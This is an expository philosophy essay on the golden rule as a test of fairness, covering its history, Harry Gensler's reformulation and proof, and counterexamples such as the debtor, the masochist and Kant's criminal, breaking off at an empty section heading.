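# The golden-rule test of fairness: would the actor accept being on the receiving end?

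## What does the golden-rule test ask?

Under the golden-rule test, an act is fair if the person who does it would be willing to be on the receiving end, and unfair otherwise. The test comes from the golden rule, the maxim that people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. Moral teachers in China, the Near East and Europe taught that maxim long before philosophers took much interest in its logic. As late as 1963, the American philosopher Marcus Singer complained in *The Golden Rule* that nobody had ever written a book on the rule and that the few articles were "usually not very searching".

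A manager with no children has to fill a weekend shift that nobody on her team wants, and she assigns it to a colleague with two small children. In the test's terms, the manager is the actor and the colleague, who is on the receiving end, is the recipient. The manager applies the test through role reversal, imagining that she is in the colleague's position and that someone with a manager's authority assigns her the shift. The act is fair if she would accept this and unfair if she would object.

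Acceptance here means willingness to undergo the act, which is weaker than wanting it. Nobody on the team wants the shift, so if the test required wanting, every way of filling it would be unfair. The manager may not want to lose her Saturday and still be willing to, because somebody has to work and she can see why she was chosen.

Her answer depends largely on what she pictures. She might accept giving up a free Saturday but not having to find someone to mind two small children at three days' notice. The philosopher Harry Gensler worded the rule so that she has to imagine the colleague's circumstances, not her own.

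### Positive and negative forms

The maxim has a positive form (treat others as you wish them to treat you) and a negative form (do not treat others as you would not wish them to treat you). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* calls the negative form by its common nickname, the silver rule, and associates it with restraint and avoiding harm. The positive form looks much more demanding. If a manager would hate for a boss to assign her a Saturday shift, the negative form forbids her to assign it to a colleague. Under the positive form, she may have to work the shift herself, since she would want a boss to do that for her.

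Philosophers disagree about whether the positive and negative forms of the rule differ in more than wording. Gensler holds that they do not, because anyone can rewrite a positive instruction as a negative one and vice versa. For example, "offer to take the shift" becomes "do not leave the shift to him". Alan Tapper agrees in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, a paper otherwise hostile to the rule. Singer granted a difference of emphasis, and so of rhetoric and psychology, but no logical or moral one. Robert Allinson, in *Hillel and Confucius*, replies that the emphasis matters a good deal in itself, since the Jewish and Confucian traditions, both known for the sophistication of their ethics, each chose the prohibition to state a core principle.

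The rewriting works, but only if not doing something counts as a way of treating someone. The golden-rule test needs that assumption anyway. When the manager refuses to swap a shift, she is treating her colleague in a certain way, and she can ask whether she would accept the same refusal.

Both wordings are about what the actor wishes, while the test is about what the actor would accept, which makes it less demanding than the positive form sounds. Most people would like their boss to double their pay, but a boss who declines can still pass the test, because she may be willing for her own boss to decline. Gensler uses the name Doormat Fallacy for the belief that the golden rule obliges people always to do what others want. As Tapper reports the point, people may refuse a request if they are willing for others to refuse them in similar circumstances. The rule also differs from what Philosophy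 Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited* describes as its inversion, "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them", which taken at face value would require perfect altruism.

### From Confucius to Hobbes

The best-known early statement of the golden rule is in the *Analects*, a collection of sayings associated with Confucius (traditionally 551–479 BCE). The disciple Zigong asks for one adage to guide a whole life. Confucius answers with the word *shu*, which Lippiello translates as "empathy" in *A Confucian Adage for Life*. Confucius then explains the word in the negative form, "What you don't want done to yourself, do not do to others."

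It is uncertain how much of this goes back to Confucius himself. The text of the *Analects* became fixed only in the second century BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius*, and some scholars suspect that later writers inserted the golden-rule passages, which are oddly abstract compared with the rest of the book. Brooks and Brooks (2001), in *Analects Worksheet*, date one of these passages to about 470 BCE and read it as Confucius rejecting the maxim. By their dating, the first passage in which he recommends it is from about 326 BCE, a century and a half after his death.

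In Jewish writing the prohibition appears in the Book of Tobit, which Intertextual Bible's *Texts in Conversation* dates to 225–175 BCE. The famous version is a story in the Babylonian Talmud (Shabbat 31a) about Hillel, a rabbi from around the turn of the era. A gentile offers to convert if someone will teach him the whole Torah while he stands on one foot. Shammai, a rival teacher, pushes him away with a builder's measuring stick. Hillel tells the man not to do to his neighbour what is hateful to himself, and adds that the rest is commentary, which he should go and learn. The Gospels of Matthew (7:12) and Luke (6:31) put the rule in the positive form, "Do to others as you would have them do to you", the wording most English speakers know. The name "golden rule" came from Anglican preachers in the early seventeenth century.

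The "others" in these texts often meant fewer people than a modern reader assumes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people in traditional cultures took the word to mean only their kin and those of their own class, sex or occupation. A test of fairness has to drop that limit, so the colleague with the weekend shift counts as a recipient whatever his rank.

Thomas Hobbes brought the rule into modern political philosophy in *Leviathan* (1651). He derived a long series of what he called laws of nature, the terms on which people can live at peace, but conceded that most readers would be too busy or careless to follow the derivation. For them he offered "one easy sum, intelligible even to the meanest capacity", which is the golden rule in its negative form. Hobbes wrote that when other people's actions seem too heavy weighed against a person's own, he should swap the two sides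 of the balance, so that "his own passions and self-love may add nothing to the weight".

### From a rule of conduct to a criterion

Someone who follows Hobbes's instruction already has two actions in view and wants to know whether they have weighed them evenly. Hillel's rule guides a person who is deciding how to act, while Hobbes's is a criterion for judging whether an act already described is fair. The legal scholar Neil Duxbury (2009) separates the same two uses, treating the golden rule both as a basis for moral action and as a standard for assessing judicial decisions, legal rules and proposals for reform. He defends it as a principle of fairness.

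As a criterion, the rule only tests acts that someone has already thought of. It will not give the manager the idea of hiring a temp for weekends, but she can use it to test that idea once someone has suggested it. The colleague, a union representative or a stranger reading the rota can also apply it by asking whether she would accept the same treatment, and they may judge this better than she does.

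The test also has far less to cover than all of morality. Admirers have called the golden rule a summary of morality, and Tapper argues that it fails as one for four reasons. Two concern benevolence: the rule is no special help in seeing when someone needs help, and it cannot make a selfish person generous. These objections don't apply to a criterion of fairness, which was never meant to do either. The other two concern justice, and they do apply. The rule makes no allowance for people who never return good treatment (despite a common nickname, it is not a rule of reciprocity), and a debtor still owes a debt even if they wouldn't mind going unpaid in the creditor's place.

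There is also a case against turning the golden rule into a criterion at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the rule as mainly a psychological device for drawing people out of self-absorption, which parents use on children ("How would you feel if?") and which relies on a small community's shared expectations to fill in the details. On this view, theories that remove the rule from that setting "likely mutilate it beyond recognition". This may well be true of the maxim, but a criterion built from it is a different tool and could work or fail on its own merits.

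### No exemption for the actor

In role reversal, the actor judges the act without regard to which of the two people she is. The other facts stay the same, including the shift, the children, the short notice and who worked last weekend. Suppose the manager thinks the act is all right when she does it but objectionable when it is done to her, with those facts unchanged. The only difference is which person she is, and that gives nobody else a reason to agree with her. The test expresses impartiality in the sense that the actor may claim an exemption for having worked the last three weekends, or for a bad back, but not merely for being the actor. Duxbury describes the principle as a refusal to tolerate double standards where cases are relevantly similar.

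Impartiality in general is a looser idea than the golden-rule test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) takes its definition from the philosopher Bernard Gert: a person is impartial toward a group, in a given respect, if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. Suppose a parent promises an heirloom to one of two sons, then tosses a coin to decide which son gets it. The parent is impartial by this definition but still does wrong. The parent could recognize the wrong by imagining being the son who was promised the heirloom, at least if the parent would resent someone tossing a coin over a thing promised to him.

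Impartiality of this kind allows people to be treated differently. The same encyclopedia entry uses Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal. A court that gave every defendant a year in prison, guilty or innocent, would treat them equally, but not as equals. The manager may give her colleague fewer weekends because he has children, or more because he worked none last month, so long as she would accept the same reasons in his place. Some favouritism also passes the test, since a mother who puts her own child first is usually content for other parents to do the same.

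Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, argued that the golden rule presupposes a knowledge of justice and cannot impart it. Tapper uses this argument against Singer, who had read the rule as a demand that the same standards apply to everybody's conduct. Once those standards are in place, Tapper says, they settle how to act and the rule adds nothing. Tapper is right that the manager cannot learn from the test whether children ought to count when someone draws up a rota. But she can learn, without any agreed standard, that she would count them if they were hers and is leaving them out because they are his. If she would leave them out in both cases, she passes, and anyone who thinks she is wrong will need another argument.

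It is awkward to let the actor judge her own case. In the same chapter as the image of the balance, Hobbes insists that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause" and requires people in a dispute to submit to a third party. Imagining herself on the receiving end removes the actor's advantage from the question, but it doesn't guarantee that she will answer honestly.

### Acts, distributions, procedures and institutions

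People call several sorts of thing fair or unfair, and the weekend shift involves at least four of them. The first is the manager's act of moving the shift. The second is the distribution of weekends over the year, which might be lopsided even if every decision behind it was reasonable. The third is the procedure for filling the rota, which could be seniority, a lottery or the manager's discretion. The fourth is the institution that gives managers such powers over other people's Saturdays. One of these can be fair when another is not, as when a manager hands out a shift fairly within a grossly unfair system or cheats a colleague within a good one.

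The test was made for acts, because it needs someone who does something and someone affected by it, so that the two can change places. A distribution has no actor as such. A procedure may have an author, but it affects dozens of people in different positions, and the author would have to consider each of them in turn. Institutions raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, which is one reason John Rawls judged their principles from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which position they will occupy. Judging an act is also separate from judging the actor's character. Hobbes held that someone can act unjustly once or twice and still be a just person, and a manager who fails the test over one shift is not an unfair manager for that reason alone.

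People still extend the test to laws and social conventions. Duxbury applies golden-rule reasoning to statutes and court rulings, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, despite its doubts about theory, allows that the rule can serve as a procedural standard for judging whether certain social conventions are legitimate. Anyone who extends the test this way has to specify who the actor is. With a statute, the actor could be the legislators, the voters or the official who enforces it, and they might not all accept the same things.

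A formal criterion is useful because people who agree on the golden rule often disagree about what follows from it. Such a criterion would have to give a definite verdict on an act, and the same verdict to everyone who applied it correctly. The familiar wording meets neither requirement. For example, a manager who enjoys working Saturdays and one who dreads them could apply it to the same colleague and the same shift and reach opposite answers.

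## What exactly must the actor be willing to accept?

The manager who enjoys Saturdays and the one who dreads them disagree because each considers her own taste and not her colleague's situation. Both are following what the Jesuit logician Gensler calls the literal golden rule: whatever you want somebody to do to you, do that same thing to them. Gensler (2013), in *Persia and the Golden Rule*, allows that this often works. For example, if you want Leila to be kind to you, you should be kind to Leila. But the literal rule also produces some very silly results, and he thinks these are why many academics dismiss the golden rule as a folk proverb. His own version changes the wording to try to avoid these results.

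### The recipient's circumstances

William Simkulet (2014), reviewing Gensler's *Ethics and the Golden Rule*, retells a story from the book. A monkey sees a fish, thinks that it wouldn't want to be stuck in the water itself, and pulls the fish out, which harms the fish. The monkey follows the literal rule correctly, but it makes the mistake of imagining itself in the water as a monkey rather than as a fish.

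People make the same mistake when they apply the rule literally to someone whose needs differ from their own. A daughter with normal hearing does not want her father to raise his voice to her, so under the literal rule she should not raise hers to him, even if he is hard of hearing. Under the same rule, a patient who wants his doctor to remove his appendix should remove the doctor's.

Gensler's remedy is the same-situation clause, which requires the actor to imagine receiving the act in the recipient's circumstances. The daughter imagines being hard of hearing and finds that she would want people to speak up. Circumstances include tastes as well as physical condition. If a waiter who hates broccoli is serving a customer who ordered it, the waiter has to imagine liking broccoli and ordering it. Likewise, both managers now have to imagine the same Saturday, as it would be for this colleague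 with his two children, and their own feelings about Saturdays no longer matter.

In a chronology that Kamran Mofid reproduces on his blog, Gensler names Francis of Assisi, around 1220, as the earliest author he knows of to include a similar-situation clause in the rule. Francis blessed anyone who supports a weak neighbour as he would want to be supported "were he in a similar situation". The idea may be much older, since the chronology also includes the goddess Calypso's promise, in Homer's *Odyssey*, to be as careful for Odysseus as she would be for herself "in like need".

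The actor imagines the same situation with herself and the recipient in each other's places. Marvin Katz, a contributor to jorndoe's forum thread *Gensler's Golden Rule* (2022), thought that no two situations could be the same, since the time alone would differ, but the actor doesn't need to find a second real situation that matches the first. Gensler says she can imagine having either all of the recipient's properties or only those she thinks are or might be relevant to the decision. Only the second option is possible in practice, though it lets a dishonest actor leave out inconvenient facts. The words "might be" give some protection against this, because they require her to include facts of doubtful relevance.

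### The actor's present attitude

A new difficulty arises if the actor must imagine having the recipient's desires. Suppose an addict asks a friend to steal some pills for her. The friend imagines being addicted and craving the pills. He would then consent to someone stealing them for him and would not consent to a refusal, so it seems he has to steal them. By the same reasoning, nobody could turn away a pushy salesman or fail a student who had done no work.

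Gensler answers that the friend should have asked a question beginning "Am I now willing", about what he accepts today for a case in which he is an addict. English speakers tend to ask instead how they would want people to treat them if they were in the other person's place, which makes the recipient's wishes binding. Most people who imagine themselves addicted would now prefer their friends to refuse. Gensler's own example is a two-year-old, Darius, who keeps putting his fingers into electrical outlets. Darius does not want his father to punish him, but his father can do so because he is now willing that his own parents should have punished him in such a case. The father may even be thankful that they did, though he was not pleased at the time.

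The present-attitude clause separates the craving, which belongs to the imagined recipient, from the willingness, which belongs to the actual actor. Readers of Gensler easily confuse the two. Michael McCullough (2019), in *The Golden Rule: Gold or Fool's Gold?*, describes the actor as checking the act against how she would want people to treat her if she shared the other person's beliefs and desires, which would let the addict's craving decide. Dan Flores (2018), in *The Not So Golden Rule*, makes the opposite mistake. He explains the clause with a judge who imagines being the criminal, and he puts the judge's present attitudes into the criminal's head. On that reading, the waiter would picture himself at the customer's table still hating broccoli. Flores does quote the sentence that settles the matter, in which Gensler writes that the rule "is about our present reaction to a hypothetical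 case".

A drawback of the clause is that it leaves the final judgment to the actor, and the recipient's protest becomes one more fact for her to consider. For example, someone who despises addicts might be quite willing now for the police to lock him up if he ever became one.

### A ban on a combination

With both clauses in place, Gensler's formula is "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." He explains it as a ban on combining two things:

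- I do A to another person.
- I am unwilling that A be done to me in the same situation.

He illustrates it with a story that the Brothers Grimm published in 1812. A couple make the old grandfather eat alone because he slobbers and spills his food. When he breaks his bowl, they scold him and buy him a cheap wooden one. Then they find their small son carving a wooden bowl, which he says is for them to use when they are old and have to eat alone. They are appalled, which shows that they were treating the old man in a way they were unwilling to have their son treat them.

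Gensler avoids the form "if you want X, do X" because it turns a bad desire into an instruction to behave badly. The masochist is the stock example. Gensler also mentions a man who wants other people to hate him, and who under the literal rule would have to hate them. Gensler's own rule instead bans treating others in a way one is unwilling to be treated. If the man is kind to others but unwilling that anyone be kind to him, he is inconsistent, but one way to fix this is to learn to put up with kindness. The word "only" in the rule limits how the actor may treat people without requiring any particular act.

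### From conscientiousness to consent

Gensler counts the combination as inconsistent even though the couple have not contradicted themselves in words. He derives the ban from two requirements that he thinks any consistent person meets. The first is conscientiousness, which means living in harmony with one's moral beliefs. The second is impartiality, which means evaluating similar actions similarly, whoever is involved. Impartiality is close to universalizability, the principle from which R. M. Hare built his own argument. The chapters of Gensler's *Formal Ethics* follow the order of the proof, from conscientiousness to impartiality to the golden rule.

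Four letters are enough to write the argument down. Let A be the act, here making someone eat alone.

- D: I do A to another person.
- P: I believe it is all right for me to do A to them.
- R: I believe it would be all right for someone to do A to me in the same situation.
- W: I am willing that someone do A to me in the same situation.

The arrow means "only if", and each line holds for a consistent person.

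| Ground | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | I make him eat alone only if I believe that this is all right. | D → P |
| Impartiality | I believe that only if I also believe it would be all right with our places reversed. | P → R |
| Conscientiousness | I believe that only if I am willing to eat alone in the same situation. | R → W |
| Conclusion | I make him eat alone only if I am willing to eat alone in the same situation. | D → W |

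The conclusion is another way of writing not-(D and not-W), which is the ban. Gensler's logic textbook has a fully symbolic version in 35 steps.

The move from P to R is the most secure, since all it denies the actor is an exemption for being the actor.

The move from D to P is demanding, because people often act without forming any view on whether the act is permissible. A manager who fills in the rota without thinking isn't going against her beliefs, because she has none on the matter. Gensler still counts her as inconsistent, since on his account a consistent person acts only when she believes the act is permissible. Reading P as what she would say if asked is more lenient, and probably enough for the proof.

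### Wanting and consenting

The doubtful step is the one from R to W. Suppose a chess player beats her opponent and thinks there was nothing wrong with it. Being impartial, she also thinks it would be all right for someone to beat her, but she does not want to lose. If "willing" means wanting, she believes R and lacks W, so the step is false. Under the theorem, everyone who plays to win would then fail the golden-rule test, as would shopkeepers who compete for customers and applicants who go after the same job.

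One could avoid the problem by defining consent as merely believing the act permissible. The step would then hold, because W would mean the same as R. But the theorem would require only that people judge their own acts as they judge other people's, and the actor's willingness would have no separate role.

The proof needs a sense of consent in between, and the chess player suggests one. She will try to avoid losing by playing well, and if she loses she may be miserable all evening. But she won't hold it against her opponent, ask him to go easy on her, or tip over the board. Consenting in this sense means having no complaint. The step from R to W is then plausible, because resentment involves thinking that somebody has done wrong. If the player agrees that her opponent was entitled to beat her and did so fairly, she can consistently be disappointed, but she can't consistently resent him for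 it.

Gensler's wording is inconsistent on this point. He writes that people who condemn an act when they imagine it done to themselves thereby condemn their own treatment of others. This fits the chess player well, since she does not condemn her opponent. But in the same article he says the rule demands a fit between a person's act and their "desire" about how they would be treated, and that version is open to the objection.

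This consent also differs from the kind a patient gives a surgeon. The patient's consent makes permissible an operation that would otherwise be an assault. In Gensler's proof, the actor's consent follows from her belief that the act is permissible. Her consent also does not authorize anyone to act. When the manager finds that she would accept the weekend shift, her colleague has still not agreed to work it.

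A baker may think a rival has every right to open across the street, and would do the same in his place, but still be unable to help resenting him. On Gensler's view she is inconsistent, which seems harsh if it means she must either change her feelings or never open a shop near anyone else's. It is more reasonable for the test to count what she would accept after thinking it over, and most people in her position would admit that the rival had not wronged them.

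### Changing the act or the attitude

In the Grimm story, the couple let the grandfather back to the table, but the theorem did not require that. They would have been just as consistent if they had looked at the little wooden bowl and decided that eating alone would be good enough for them too when their time came. The theorem forbids only the combination of treating him this way (D) and being unwilling to be treated the same way in his place (not-W), so a person can comply by changing either one. The couple's unwillingness alone does not show that they ought to stop. They would need a further reason to think that their unwillingness was sound and their treatment of the old man was not.

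In practice, an actor who fails the test usually has to change the act rather than what they are willing to accept. The couple can set another place at the table tonight, but they can't simply decide to be content with a lonely old age. Someone who claims a change of heart just when it is convenient is probably not telling the truth about W.

The theorem also does not show where the fault lies. A person who does A but is unwilling to undergo it has broken at least one of the three links. The manager may know that she is treating her colleague badly and do it anyway, which is weakness of will. She may sincerely think it all right for her to do this to him but not for anyone to do it to her, which is a double standard. Or, like the baker, she may think it all right both ways and still resent the idea, in which case her feeling does not match her belief. Only the double standard is a failure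 of impartiality.

Gensler's proof therefore shows only that an actor is inconsistent if she does what she would not accept being done to her. The golden-rule test is supposed to show more, namely whether the act is fair. Gensler has not proved that an act is fair whenever the actor is consistent, and he does not believe this. He describes the rule as working alongside other moral norms without replacing them.

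Flores thinks this modesty concedes defeat. He argues that when the rule goes wrong, its defenders use ordinary moral principles to explain why, so people might as well use those principles from the start. This asks too much of a consistency test. An accountant who finds that the ledger and the bank statement disagree has learned something useful, even though she still has to find out which is wrong.

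### Know, imagine, test, act

Gensler turns the theorem into a four-step routine, which he abbreviates as KITA. The actor first finds out how her action would affect the other person (know). She then pictures having it done to her in the same situation (imagine). She asks whether she is now willing for it to be done to her in that situation (test). Finally, she acts toward others only in ways that pass this test (act).

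To know her colleague's situation, the manager has to ask him who looks after the children on Saturdays, what a sitter costs and what he had planned. She then has to imagine that Saturday as it would go for her in his position. Gensler means a deliberate effort, as McCullough explains, and it should cover everyone the action affects, including the rest of the team. President Kennedy made the same appeal in a 1963 speech, when he asked white Americans to imagine that, because of their skin colour, they could not vote, eat in most public restaurants or sit at the front of the bus.

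The Catholic Register, writing about Gensler's book in 2014, stressed that people should take the steps in exactly this order. The order matters because the proof concerns only the test, so an actor who skips the earlier steps can be consistent about an act she has misunderstood. This was part of the monkey's problem. Following the same-situation clause, it would have imagined being a fish, but it still would not have known how fish breathe.

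McCullough likes the routine but questions whether anyone has time for all the work it requires. This is a fair objection to a rule for daily life, but it matters less when the rule serves as a criterion, because the manager, or someone reviewing her decision, can go through the steps the following week.

Gensler wants the actor to imagine the other person's position vividly and accurately. Flores's deeper objection is that accuracy is impossible. Flores uses the film *Being John Malkovich*, in which a man called Craig experiences whatever Malkovich experiences. If Craig has exactly Malkovich's experiences, including every reaction to them, nothing is left to make him Craig, but if he is still aware of being Craig, his experiences are not quite Malkovich's. Flores concludes that nobody can truly imagine being someone else, so a rule that requires it cannot be followed.

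The argument works only against a standard that the golden-rule test doesn't need. The manager has to be right about facts such as how a man with two small children and no sitter would spend that Saturday and how much he would mind. She can be right or wrong about these without having his experiences, just as a doctor can judge correctly that an injection will hurt. Flores anticipates this response and objects that if the actor need only include the properties she thinks relevant, no one can ask her to be accurate. That doesn't follow, because she may be mistaken about what is relevant, and her colleague can tell her so.

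### Simkulet's complaint

In his review, Simkulet calls Gensler's book "egregiously sloppy". He points out that the first two pages of the opening chapter give both "Treat others as you want to be treated" and Gensler's own formula, which are not equivalent. The next chapter begins with three more versions, and Gensler uses "GR" for whichever one he is discussing. Simkulet says that when a critic produces a counterexample, Gensler accuses the critic of a fallacy instead of admitting, as he should, that the formulation was bad.

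Simkulet's main example is the addict. He reads Gensler's formula as requiring the friend to steal the pills, since an addict would consent to that. Gensler would reply that the formula only forbids things and so cannot require a theft. But its prohibitions could still leave theft as the only option. If refusing the pills is also a way of treating the addict, and the friend may not treat her in any way he would reject if he were craving them, then he may not refuse and must steal them. Simkulet's conclusion therefore follows from his reading of the formula.

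The fault is in that reading, which is partly due to Gensler's wording. In "consent to being treated in the same situation", the last four words could describe either the treatment or the consenting. Gensler means the treatment. He makes this clear by including the word "now" when he spells out the question, but the formula omits it.

Gensler defends the variety by calling the golden rule "a family of related ideas". He numbers his formula Gold 1 because he considers many others equally correct. One version puts the actor's daughter on the receiving end instead of the actor, and others apply to what a person wants or believes instead of what they do. This is a reasonable way to treat a maxim that has been worded differently for 2,500 years, but Simkulet is right that it does not work for a criterion. The versions lead to different verdicts on the same case, so a defender who can move between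 them can escape any counterexample.

Simkulet proposes instead that people should treat others "as you (currently) want to be treated" on the supposition that they were in the others' place. "Currently" means the same as Gensler's "now", so they agree about the addict. But Simkulet's rule again tells people to do what they would want done to them, whereas Gensler's forbids acting in a way they are unwilling to have others act toward them. The chess player currently wants to win even when she imagines herself in her opponent's seat, so Simkulet's rule would require her to let him win. It is better to keep Gensler's ban and add the missing "now": do not do A to another person while being unwilling now that, if you were in their situation, someone should do A to you.

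## When does the test give the wrong verdict, and can it be repaired?

With the missing "now" restored, Gensler's formula identifies people who treat others inconsistently. A test of fairness must do more than that, because it has to pass every fair act and fail every unfair one. Since at least 1785, critics have described acts for which the golden rule gives the wrong verdict. Many of their counterexamples apply only to the literal rule, but a few still apply after both of Gensler's added clauses.

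### Unfair acts that pass

In *Man and Superman* (1903), George Bernard Shaw advised against treating others as you would like them to treat you, because "Their tastes may not be the same." Tapper points out that this objection would defeat the rule completely only if people shared no tastes, and they share a great many. The same-situation clause deals with most of the remaining differences, such as a host's love of broccoli and her guest's dislike of it.

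Tapper also mentions a stronger form of Shaw's objection, in which people differ in their values as well as their tastes. This is harder to answer. The host can easily set aside her fondness for broccoli when she imagines being the guest, but she still judges what she imagines by her present convictions.

The most familiar counterexample is the masochist, who would be glad for other people to hurt him, so the rule seems to permit him to hurt them. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Redux* identifies a deeper problem, which is that the rule has no content of its own because it leaves completely open what a person would have others do. The article's remedy is to assume that human beings have standard desires. For example, if everybody would like a passing stranger to rescue them from quicksand, then a stranger who follows the rule will rescue them.

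That helps with quicksand, but the masochist's desires are not standard. The same-situation clause answers him better. His victim hates pain, so he has to imagine hating it too, and even a masochist is normally unwilling for people to hurt him in ways he would hate. He still passes only if he is willing now for others to torment him in a case where he would get no pleasure from it. Such a masochist resembles the consistent fanatic, who is a problem for Hare's argument, and Gensler would say that his desire is flawed. According to Tapper, Gensler holds that a desire can be flawed because it is immoral, psychologically unhealthy or based on false information. His example of an unhealthy desire is wanting everyone to hurt you.

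In Tapper's own counterexample, a man who owes someone $100 asks how he would want to be treated if he were owed the money instead. He finds that he wouldn't care about being repaid, so he concludes that he need not pay.

The debtor is a harder case than the masochist. Gensler can trace the masochist's strange verdict to a strange desire, but the debtor may be carefree about possessions, or so generous that he puts other people's interests ahead of his own. Neither attitude is immoral or unhealthy, and his desire is rather admirable. He isn't mistaken about the facts either, yet he still ought to pay.

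The debtor may have answered too quickly. If his creditor is short of money and will mind losing $100, he has to imagine being short of money and minding the loss himself, and many carefree people would then change their answer. But a thoroughly unworldly debtor might not. When he imagines being hard up and worried about $100, he is quite willing now for someone not to repay him in that situation, because he thinks people in that state would do well to worry less about money.

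The debtor's mistake, as Tapper explains it, is to treat his debt as his own to waive, when only the creditor can waive it. When the debtor finds that he is willing to go unpaid, he waives an imaginary claim of his own and then behaves as though this had cancelled his creditor's real one. The same goes for promises and any other obligation.

The best reply is that nobody can forgive a debt that doesn't exist. If the debtor thinks of himself as letting the money go, he must believe that the imaginary borrower owes it to him. Impartiality then requires him to believe that he owes his creditor $100, however little he cares about money. This is a good argument, but it relies on his beliefs about debts, not on his willingness to go unpaid. Gensler's proof goes only from belief to willingness, because people are sometimes willing to put up with things they believe are wrong.

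### Kant's footnote

Immanuel Kant discussed the golden rule in a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He had just argued that someone who makes a lying promise uses the other person merely as a means. He warned readers not to think that the common saying *quod tibi non vis fieri* ("what you do not want done to you"), the negative form of the rule, would have served just as well. Kant regarded the saying as merely derived from his own principle, with various limitations. He held that it could not be a universal law because it contains no basis for duties to oneself, duties of benevolence or strict obligations to others.

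The golden rule leaves out duties to oneself, but a test of fairness does not need them, since it applies only when an act has a recipient. In *Clarifying Singer's Golden Rule*, Gould worries that because of this omission, a society with no other ethic would place little value on the intellect and might come to care mainly about economic success. This may be a reason to want other principles as well, but it does not show that the test misjudges how one person treats another.

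Kant remarks that "many a one would gladly consent that others should not benefit him" if this excused him from benefiting them. Someone who says this is probably picturing his own comfortable life. The same-situation clause requires him to imagine himself in the quicksand, where the bargain is much less attractive. A very hardy person might still accept it, and he would then pass the test while walking past someone who was sinking. He is a weaker counterexample than the debtor because it is debatable whether he is unfair or only hard-hearted.

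Kant uses the example of a criminal to show that the golden rule fails for strict obligations. The criminal could argue that the judge would not want to be sent to prison, so she may not send him there. If he is applying the rule correctly, a perfectly fair sentence fails the test, and so does almost every other punishment.

*The Golden Rule Revisited*, in Philosophy Now, has the judge answer that she would not want to go to prison unless she had committed a crime. This can't be quite right, because people who have committed crimes don't usually want to go to prison either. A better answer is that she is willing now for a judge to imprison her if she ever does what this man did, even though she would dread the sentence at her own trial.

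The criminal gets the result he wants by treating himself as the only recipient. Releasing him would also affect the shopkeeper he robbed and anyone he robs next, and she can ask whether she would accept his release if she were in their place. Gensler's routine already requires her to ask this, since it covers everyone the action affects.

The judge's reply is sound, but it does not guarantee that a fair sentence will pass the test. A tender-hearted judge might be unwilling to serve five years for burglary even if she were guilty, and also unwilling to see the burglar go free if she were the householder. Jailing the burglar and freeing the burglar would then both fail. She would have to weigh one person's loss against another's, and the test as described so far includes no way to do that.

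Convictions, like a tender heart, can make someone fail the test even though she has acted fairly. Suppose a doctor's religion forbids blood transfusions, and she gives one to a patient who does not share her religion and has asked for it. She can imagine having lost the blood, wanting the transfusion and no longer believing in her religion. She may still not want, now, anyone to give her a transfusion in that case, just as most people do not want their friends to bring them drugs if they become addicted. If so, she fails the test, although she has treated her patient fairly.

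A doctor who thinks transfusions are wrong but gives one anyway fails the test, even though her patient has nothing to complain about. A defender of the test could reply that her failure is a sign of a real problem, since she is acting against her conscience, but that has no bearing on whether she treats the patient fairly.

### Describing the act more generally

The doctor passes the test if she describes her action in a different way. She may be unwilling to receive a transfusion, but she would be glad for other doctors to give her the treatment she has chosen.

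Herman Melville joked about this kind of redescription in *Moby-Dick* (1851). Ishmael, the Presbyterian narrator, shares a room at an inn with Queequeg, a harpooner from the South Seas who worships a small wooden idol and seems to want company. Ishmael reasons that God wills him to do to his fellow man what he would have his fellow man do to him. He would like Queequeg to join him in Presbyterian worship, so he concludes that he must join Queequeg in his. He helps prop up the idol and offers it a burnt biscuit.

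Ishmael reaches this conclusion by describing the act he wants from Queequeg as joining a friend in the friend's own form of worship. If he had described it as Presbyterian worship, the same wish would have had him singing psalms at Queequeg. (He also had an easier way out. Much as he wanted Queequeg to join him, he would presumably have accepted a refusal, so he was free to refuse.)

Marcus Singer's demand for the same standards on both sides is similarly general. In the wording Gould quotes, it involves respecting other people's wishes but "not necessarily acceding to" them. Shaw's objection is then much weaker, because hosts with different tastes can all agree to serve their guests something the guests like.

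Any act has many general descriptions, and the test's verdict can depend on which one we choose. Ishmael should have preached to Queequeg if what he wanted for himself was help in finding the true religion, but he should have left Queequeg alone if it was to be left to pray in peace. The debtor passes if we describe him as "being relaxed about money", but not if we describe him as "keeping what belongs to someone else". The judge fails if we say she is "locking a man in a cell", though the same act passes as "giving a burglar the sentence the law lays down".

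All these descriptions are true, and none makes an exception for the actor. To choose between them, a person must already know which features of the act affect its fairness, and anyone who knew that would have much less need of a test.

### Asking what the recipient wants

Another repair, often called the platinum rule, is to go by the recipient's wishes instead of the actor's. It gives the right answer for the guest who hates broccoli, the masochist's victim and the doctor's patient. It also handles the debtor's case, because the creditor wants her $100.

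But the criminal wants to go home, and under the platinum rule the judge has to let him. Philosophy Now mentions even worse requests, such as demanding that someone hand over his property or become a slave. The rule is also no help when recipients want incompatible things. Nobody on the manager's team wants the weekend shift, so whoever gets it will be treated in a way they don't want.

Philosophy Now suggests that the platinum rule may work better for medical decisions about withdrawing life support or attempting heroic surgery. This seems right, probably because such decisions are mainly about the patient's own body and life, over which he already has authority. The creditor likewise has authority over whether to insist on her $100, but the criminal has none over his sentence. The platinum rule works where the recipient is entitled to decide. It therefore assumes an answer to who may decide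 what, which is often what people are arguing about when they call something unfair.

The rule also assumes that the actor can find out what the recipient wants. Philosophy Now describes a case from the philosopher Michael Sandel, in which an elderly mother asks for news of a son who has died in an accident. If her other child asks whether she would rather not know, the question will give the news away. Under the golden rule, the child can at least consider what they would want in her place, though people will differ on that.

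The golden-rule test turns into the platinum rule if the actor takes role reversal too far. Tullberg (2012), in *The Golden Rule of Benevolence versus the Silver Rule of Reciprocity*, considers someone who says, "If I were the managing director, I would not have fired that employee." If the speaker had the director's thoughts and feelings as well as the director's job, he would have done what the director did. Tullberg concludes that people must keep some of their own standards when they imagine themselves in another person's position. The present-attitude clause is one way to do this, but the standards it keeps include the doctor's religion and the debtor's unworldliness.

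### Taking desires out of the rule

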